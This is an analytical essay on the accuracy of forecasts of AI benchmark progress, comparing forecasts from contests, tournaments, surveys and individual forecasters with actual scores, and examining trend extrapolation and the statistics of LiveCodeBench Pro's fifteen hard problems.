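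Steinhardt had thought even the contest's forecasts for MATH were aggressive. After the first results, he made his own predictions for June 2023, which he reviewed in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had slightly overestimated it. The MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th percentile. Hypermind's forecasters did much worse on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5% when Steinhardt made his.

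In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt combined trends with estimates of how much particular improvements would help. His considerations included the past rate of progress on MATH, whether Minerva's methods could be scaled up, and which errors would be easy to fix. One estimate assumed that progress would continue at 60% of its earlier pace. This gave a score of 71% for June 2023, close to the actual 69.6%.

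His list of possible improvements added up to about 14 points, but the actual gain was about 19. He had expected only some of the improvements to happen, but most did. He had also forgotten that new models would train on more data.

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, did slightly better than Steinhardt for 2023. Its later record looks even better, but forecasters can revise their answers until a question closes. On Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), the final median was 95% and the result was 94.8%. That question closed on the day it was settled, so the close match is little evidence of how accurate forecasts are a year ahead. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the median was 86.6% and the result was 86.4%, but the median is undated and may include forecasts made after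 GPT-4 had reached that score.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast many threats to humanity and some measures of AI progress, then tried to change each other's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that models achieved:

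| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The AI experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Steinhardt reports that the AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%. Metaculus resolved its question about the best score before 2025 at 94.8%.

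Some superforecasters started from an outdated score. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the 50.3% that Minerva had just reached. Steinhardt thinks they had not accounted for Minerva's result. They raised their forecasts in the final stage, and one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

### The AI Digest surveys

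The Cybench forecast that fell 20 points short came from a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI. Most of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines could outperform people at every task. They were therefore not a typical sample, although those who expected such machines sooner were about as accurate as the rest.

The survey covered five benchmarks, and Epoch AI considers the median forecasts good on most of them. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On OSWorld, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, but the test's developers had updated most of its tasks in July.

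SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which respondents predicted too much progress; their median forecast was 88%. Some had argued that scores on the steep part of an S-curve usually rise quickly until the test is saturated. Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that this did not happen, because the many models in its own runs had together solved 87% of the problems.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it. As a group, respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well, though only about 130 to 150 people gave usable ranges for each benchmark.

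The AI Digest has also run a survey about 2026, which nobody can fully score until the year ends.

### AI 2027, Cotra and other individual forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecast that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.9% that August and still below 85% at the end of the year. The scenario describes faster progress than its writers' median expectation, which may partly explain the error.

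Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest's 2025 survey, made the forecast of time horizons that looked too conservative by early March 2026. She also estimated the chances of ten achievements in 2026, giving five of them an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance. She scored these forecasts in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

Of the easier achievements, AI systems had already finished a Pokémon game and earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether they had written a publishable mathematics paper, one of the harder achievements, and the other four had not happened.

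Cotra's probabilities imply about four easier achievements and one harder one by the end of the year, and the results so far roughly match that. But she concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead, while planning events and making videos were about on schedule. She notes that tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI. Contest programming problems are very precisely specified, which is a reason to expect faster progress on them than on practical work.

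Other forecasters overestimated progress on hard tests. *2025 in AI predictions* records one person's forecast that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam would reach 75% by the end of 2025. The actual best score was 37.2%. Most of the predictions the post checked were too optimistic, but it warns that people who make bold public predictions tend to expect impressive AI.

### The errors together

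The next table lists the forecasts that have both a central estimate and a result. The error is the forecast minus the result, so a negative number means forecasters expected too little progress. The starting score is the best one published when they made the forecast. Where two scores are given, they are from before and after OpenAI announced o3. The last column records whether the forecasters extended a trend, as far as their published methods or reasons show.

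| Test and date | Forecaster | Start | Forecast | Result | Error | Extended a trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 | unknown |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind | | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 | unknown |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind | 67.5% | 72.5% | 86.4% | −13.9 | unknown |
| MATH, end of 2024 | tournament experts | 50.3% | 80% | 94.8% | −14.8 | unknown |
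| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 71.7% | 85% | 74.9% | +10.1 | unknown |
| SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | Pimpale and colleagues | 71.7% | 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 | yes |
| Cybench, January 2026 | Pimpale and colleagues | 35% | 66% | 82% | −16 | yes |
| RE-Bench, January 2026 | Pimpale and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.40 | yes |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 55.0% / 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | some respondents |
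| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 | some did not |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | unclear |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 2.0% / 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | unknown |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 0.60 / 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | some respondents |

### Whether extending a trend helped

Only the three forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues certainly came from extending a trend. The AI Digest survey covered the same benchmarks at about the same time, so its forecasts can be compared directly with theirs. The trend forecasts were slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified (off by 6 points, versus 7 for the survey) and Cybench (16 versus 20). The survey was far closer on RE-Bench, where respondents, unlike the formula, could allow for better-tuned agents.

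In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Even the median of all participants did not clearly beat it. But many of the 38 questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities such as climate technology, and an algorithm that assumed no change also beat the individual forecasters. That algorithm would have done poorly on AI benchmarks.

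The AI Digest's benchmarks show how well simple forecasting rules would have done in 2025. The next table starts from the scores after o3 and leaves out RE-Bench, whose scores are not percentages. The S-curve again uses the growth rate of SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark | Start | Result | Survey median | Score doubles | Odds grow 5.55-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 80.9% | 88% | 143% (impossible) | 93% |
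| Cybench | 35% | 82% | 62% | 70% | 75% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 72.6% | 60% | 49% | 64% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40.7% | 40% | 48% | 64% |
| Average error, in points | | | 10.1 | 15.5 | 12.7 |

The doubling trend is less accurate than the survey and the S-curve, even if its impossible 143% forecast is counted as 100%. Assuming no change would have been much worse still, with an average error of 30 points. The S-curve does slightly worse than the survey, even though it has some advantage from hindsight because its growth rate comes partly from 2025 data. With only four benchmarks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

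The starting score matters more than the choice of rule. On FrontierMath, starting from the 2.0% score before o3, a forecaster would have predicted 4% by doubling and 10% with the S-curve, both at least 30 points too low. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, and the highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%. Doubling 18.7% would have given 37%, about 3 points below the result.

### Where the errors lean

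Ten of the thirteen errors in the table of forecasts are negative, so forecasters have usually expected too little progress. By contrast, a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions about AI, mentioned in Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress.

Past forecasts only partly fit the pattern of being too low for new tests, where scores start near zero, and too high for tests near their ceiling. The first MATH forecast was too low. So was the forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro's hard tier in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and a model soon reached 33%. But the FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, and the forecast for Humanity's Last Exam was far too high.

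The evidence about ceilings is even more limited. The only three forecasts that were too high were for SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Scores on MMLU in 2023 and MATH in 2024 also turned out to be high, but the forecasts for both were about 14 points too low.

The timing of jumps in scores explains the errors at least as well. Forecasts made before a jump were too low, and several made just after one were too high. Forecasters badly underestimated MATH scores before Minerva. Afterward, Steinhardt slightly overestimated the next year's score, and the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows an undated median forecast of 76.3% for June 2023, nearly 7 points above the result.

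Forecasts for FrontierMath followed the same pattern. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards. The writer of Epoch AI's review had expected a 2025 score clearly above 50%, and attributes the error partly to reading too much into o3. After a score jumps, a forecaster should therefore start from the higher score but be wary of assuming another jump the following year.

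### Shared shocks

The thirteen errors are far from independent. All nine forecasts for 2025 and January 2026 cover a period when reasoning models spread through the industry. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves almost entirely to earlier models, and they warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low. Two of their three forecasts were too low, and both errors could have that single cause.

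The unexpected gains were also uneven across benchmarks. When OpenAI announced o3, the best score rose by 22 points on FrontierMath and 17 on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 0.01 on RE-Bench. Even a forecaster who knew that reasoning models were coming would have had to guess which tests they would affect most.

Correlation limits what forecasters can learn from many errors, just as it does when they average many tests. If the thirteen errors are equally variable and every pair has a correlation of 0.25, together they provide about as much information as three independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much as two. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but Minerva, GPT-4 and the reasoning models caused most of the large errors, so the equivalent of only two or three independent errors is plausible.

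Some forecasters also influenced others, because Steinhardt's first results were public before the tournament's final stage. The record is therefore good evidence that large surprises happen, but it only weakly indicates whether the next forecast will be too low or too high.

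## Forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems and the results

Most of those forecasts were about mathematics, software repair or general knowledge. One survey from late 2025 included a question specifically about the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, and a model soon produced a score to compare with the answers.

### The panel and the question

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The number of respondents varies between surveys, which are called waves. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists (fewer than a quarter), 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

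Early results from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) show that the experts disagreed a great deal and that each was also very unsure. Disagreement between experts and individual uncertainty each accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. The great majority of forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were predicting.

In Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, forecasters predicted the best accuracy that any model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. The Forecasting Research Institute was interested in difficult coding tasks because progress on them may show whether AI systems are becoming able to help improve AI.

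The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030. In its summary of the wave, the institute quotes some panelists' reasons for their hiring forecasts, but none for this question. It also gives no range for the 2026 forecast, so readers can't tell how much a much higher score would have surprised the experts.

### What the medians imply about growth

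The starting score of one problem in fifteen comes from the reader's comment under the institute's post. The reader wrote that four models had reached that score and that no other model had solved any hard problem. The institute doesn't give a starting score in the post, but the 33% it reports for the later result fits a set of fifteen problems.

The experts' median forecast for 2026 is close to double that score, but this is not evidence that they extrapolated a doubling trend.

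The 2030 median suggests that they did not. Going from 14% to 33% in four years means a doubling time of 39 months. The median forecasts imply one doubling in the first year and much slower growth after that, but they are medians of two separate answers and may not match any one expert's view.

Even the more optimistic superforecasters expected fairly slow growth. A rise from one in fifteen to 60% by the end of 2030 means the odds of solving a problem grow about 1.8-fold a year. The odds on SWE-bench Verified grew at that rate in its slowest period, from December 2024 to November 2025, and three times as fast over the longer period from August 2024.

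### GPT-5.2's result

After the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. According to the comment, it solved five of the fifteen problems. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 had come true about five years early.

The institute adds that the question will resolve to at least 33%, even if models do worse on later sets of problems. The experts' 2026 median will therefore be at least 19 points too low, and their 2030 median can no longer be too high.

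Contamination may have raised GPT-5.2's score. The problems appeared in contests between July and September 2025, so a model released late that year could have trained on posted solutions, depending on when its training data ended.

### How much fifteen problems can show

With so few problems, neither score is a reliable estimate of a model's success rate on hard problems in general. The next table gives 95% confidence intervals by two standard methods. The exact method is more conservative, and Wilson's is a common approximation.

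| Problems solved | Score | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 15 | 6.7% | 0.2% to 32% | 1% to 30% |
| 5 of 15 | 33% | 12% to 62% | 15% to 58% |

The intervals overlap, so a success rate of 20%, for example, is compatible with both scores, but this doesn't show that the models were equally good. If both models attempted the same fifteen problems, as the comment implies, they can be compared directly.

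Only the problems that one model solved and the other failed help show which model is better. If GPT-5.2 also solved the earlier model's one problem, there are four such problems, and GPT-5.2 solved all of them. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, 12.5% of the time. If GPT-5.2 failed the earlier model's problem, the split is five to one, and the probability of a split at least that uneven is 22%. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

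The other three models add some evidence. The four earlier models solved 4 problems in 60 attempts, while GPT-5.2 solved 5 in 15. If all five models were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 75 attempts, GPT-5.2 would get five or more of them only 1.3% of the time. However, GPT-5.2 attracted attention because its score was high, so the more relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the five models would get five or more, which is 6.6%.

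GPT-5.2 was therefore probably better at hard problems than the earlier models, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. A fivefold rise in the score could easily have come from a two- or threefold rise in the true success rate.

### Whether the earlier models were better than they looked

The commenter also objects to treating the result as a fivefold improvement. Between them, the four earlier models solved three different problems out of the fifteen, or 20%. By the commenter's count, GPT-5.2 added only two problems to those AI models could already solve, so AI capabilities as a whole had improved less than the individual scores suggest.

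The count of two is correct only if GPT-5.2 solved all three of the earlier problems. If it solved none of them, it added five, and AI models had by then solved eight of the fifteen. The benchmark's data could show which problems it solved. ooai-llm's *Source code for ooai_llm.benchmarks.livecodebench_pro*, part of a software library that reads the public leaderboard, includes a function that retrieves the verdict on each problem a model attempted.

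Comparing one model with four also puts GPT-5.2 at a disadvantage, because the combined score of 20% counts four attempts at each problem, one by each model. GPT-5.2 might have solved more than five problems with four attempts at each.

Even so, the objection shows that the starting score of 6.7% was a poor summary of what models could do. If each of the four models had solved one problem chosen at random from the fifteen, they would have solved 3.6 different problems between them on average, close to the actual three. We would expect such a result if several problems were just within reach and which one each model solved depended on luck.

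A forecaster who noticed this might have started from 20% instead, although the question was about the best single model and no single model had scored 20%. From that start, a doubling would have given 40% after a year, and growth in the odds at the SWE-bench Verified rate would have given 58%. The starting score affects the forecast more here than the choice between the two methods.

### A rule that keeps only the highest score

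LiveCodeBench Pro gets new problems every quarter, and the LEAP question keeps the highest score on any set. If the best scores on successive sets are s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₖ, the question resolves to

max(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ).

This number can rise even if the models do not improve, because a lucky run or an easy set of problems raises it permanently, while an unlucky run or a hard set never lowers it.

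Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each hard problem and never improves. On one set of fifteen problems, it has a 16% chance of solving five or more. Over four quarterly sets, it has a 51% chance of doing so at least once, and its best score will average 31%. Counting only the best score therefore overstates the model's true success rate by 11 points on average.

The same reasoning makes the experts' forecast look surprisingly low. If four models each had a one-in-fifteen chance of solving any given problem, there would be a 71% chance that at least one of them scored 13% or more on a single new set. The median expert's forecast of 14% was therefore close to what luck could have produced within a few months without any progress. The true success rates may have been lower than one in fifteen, since the four models were the best of a larger group. If they were half as high, the chance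 would be 31% for one set, but still 77% for at least one such score over four sets.

It is unclear how many panelists took the rule into account. A forecaster who considers only how good models will be is likely to give too low an answer to this kind of question.

### Scores since GPT-5.2

Later publications have reported much higher scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, but often with all three difficulty tiers combined. In their main comparison, Ficek and colleagues give one overall pass@1 for each model, averaged over eight runs. GLM 5.2 scored 83.8% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 78.2%.

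Overall scores like these are possible with almost any score on hard problems. The set from the second quarter of 2025 has 167 problems, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2*. If 15 were hard, a model that solved every easy and medium problem but no hard ones would score 91%.

The problem set may also differ from the one on which GPT-5.2 scored 33%. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, the company tested its Muse Spark models on problems from the second quarter of 2025 because this was the latest set with complete hidden tests. GPT-5.2's score is from the third quarter. Meta averaged four attempts per problem, which reduces the effect of luck in a model's answers but not the effect of having so few problems.

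Meta also tested a "Contemplating" mode on LiveCodeBench Pro, in which the system writes solutions, revises them over several rounds and combines the results into a final answer. A forecasting question about the best accuracy needs a rule on whether such systems count, because they could score much higher than the same model answering once, as the contest results of Ficek and colleagues' system suggest.

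Scores on other hard programming tests can't replace the missing results. *BenchEvolver* (2026) presents a method for turning problems that models already solve into harder ones. It applies the method to problems from the original LiveCodeBench to build LiveCodeBench-Plus, which has 64 rewritten problems and 27 difficult original ones. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 62.6%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 27.5%, compared with 78.2% on LiveCodeBench Pro. The developers chose the problems partly for their difficulty, so low scores were to be expected.

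Elo ratings give a better indication. Codesota lists later models' LiveCodeBench Pro ratings, which are on the standard Codeforces scale. The next table uses the Elo formula to convert these ratings into each model's chance of solving a hard problem.

| Model | Rating | Chance on a problem rated 3000 | Chance on a problem rated 3200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2176 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2439 | 3.8% | 1.2% |
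| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2887 | 34% | 14% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating implies that it would solve about two to five hard problems in fifteen, depending on their difficulty. GPT-5.2 solved five, so its result is consistent with what other leading models could soon do. Stronger models followed both in 2026, so the final result will likely be above 33%.

### What each position would have predicted

The forecasts in the next table start from a score of one problem in fifteen in late 2025. The table includes the straight line fitted to SWE-bench Verified scores as an alternative to the S-curve.

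| Forecast | After a year | Reaches 33% |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert | 14% | end of 2030 |
| Score doubles each year | 13% | early 2028 |
| Odds grow 5.55-fold each year | 28% | early 2027 |
| Score rises by 38 points each year | 45% | August 2026 |

The question will resolve to at least 33%, so the S-curve's forecast of 28% is certain to be closer than the doubling trend's 13%. The straight line's forecast will be closer still if the best score in 2026 is 40% or more, which requires solving only one more of the fifteen problems.

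This ranking depends on the growth rates as well as the shapes of the curves. At the growth rate of SWE-bench Pro scores from September 2025 to August 2026, constant doubling gives 26% after a year and an S-curve gives 55%. At the growth rate of FrontierMath scores after o3, the two methods give 11% and 13%, both far too low. The LEAP result counts against yearly doubling on this test, but a shorter doubling time would have forecast the result well.

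The timing of the result also makes it less useful for choosing between the methods, because GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey, long before the one-year forecasts were due. The next table gives the success rate each method predicts two months after the starting score, which is the assumed timing of the result, and after a full year. It also gives the chance that a model with each success rate would solve at least five of fifteen problems.

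| | Predicted after two months | Chance of five or more | Predicted after a year | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 6.7% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% |
| Score doubles each year | 7.5% | 0.4% | 13% | 4% |
| Odds grow 5.55-fold each year | 8.7% | 0.7% | 28% | 43% |

When GPT-5.2 took the test, the two methods gave nearly the same forecast, and both made its score look very unlikely. Comparing only the one-year figures would therefore wrongly suggest that the result strongly favours the S-curve. A sudden jump between models, or a starting score that was too low through bad luck, explains the score better than either smooth curve. If the true success rate had already been 20%, there would have been a 16% chance of a score of five or more.

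Forecasters who judge hard problems separately did not offer a single number. Some of them expected scores to stay near zero until models learned to find unusual ideas. Every model scored 0% in June 2025, but the result only months later shows that models were already starting to overcome any such barrier. These forecasters had also warned that scores on other tests could not be used to predict when models would start solving the hard problems, and a sudden jump is consistent with that warning.

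The Elo version of this position allows for such a jump. Going from solving one problem in fifteen to solving five multiplies the odds of solving a problem by seven, which requires a gain of about 340 rating points if all the problems are equally hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating is almost 450 points above Gemini 3 Pro's. A forecaster who expected a gain of that size could have predicted GPT-5.2's score, but would have needed a reason to expect it so soon.

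More problems would make the comparison between methods much clearer. A forecaster would need results on about 75 hard problems to tell a true success rate of 13% from one of 28%, with a 5% risk of error either way. At fifteen problems a quarter, collecting that many would take more than a year, and the models would have changed by then.
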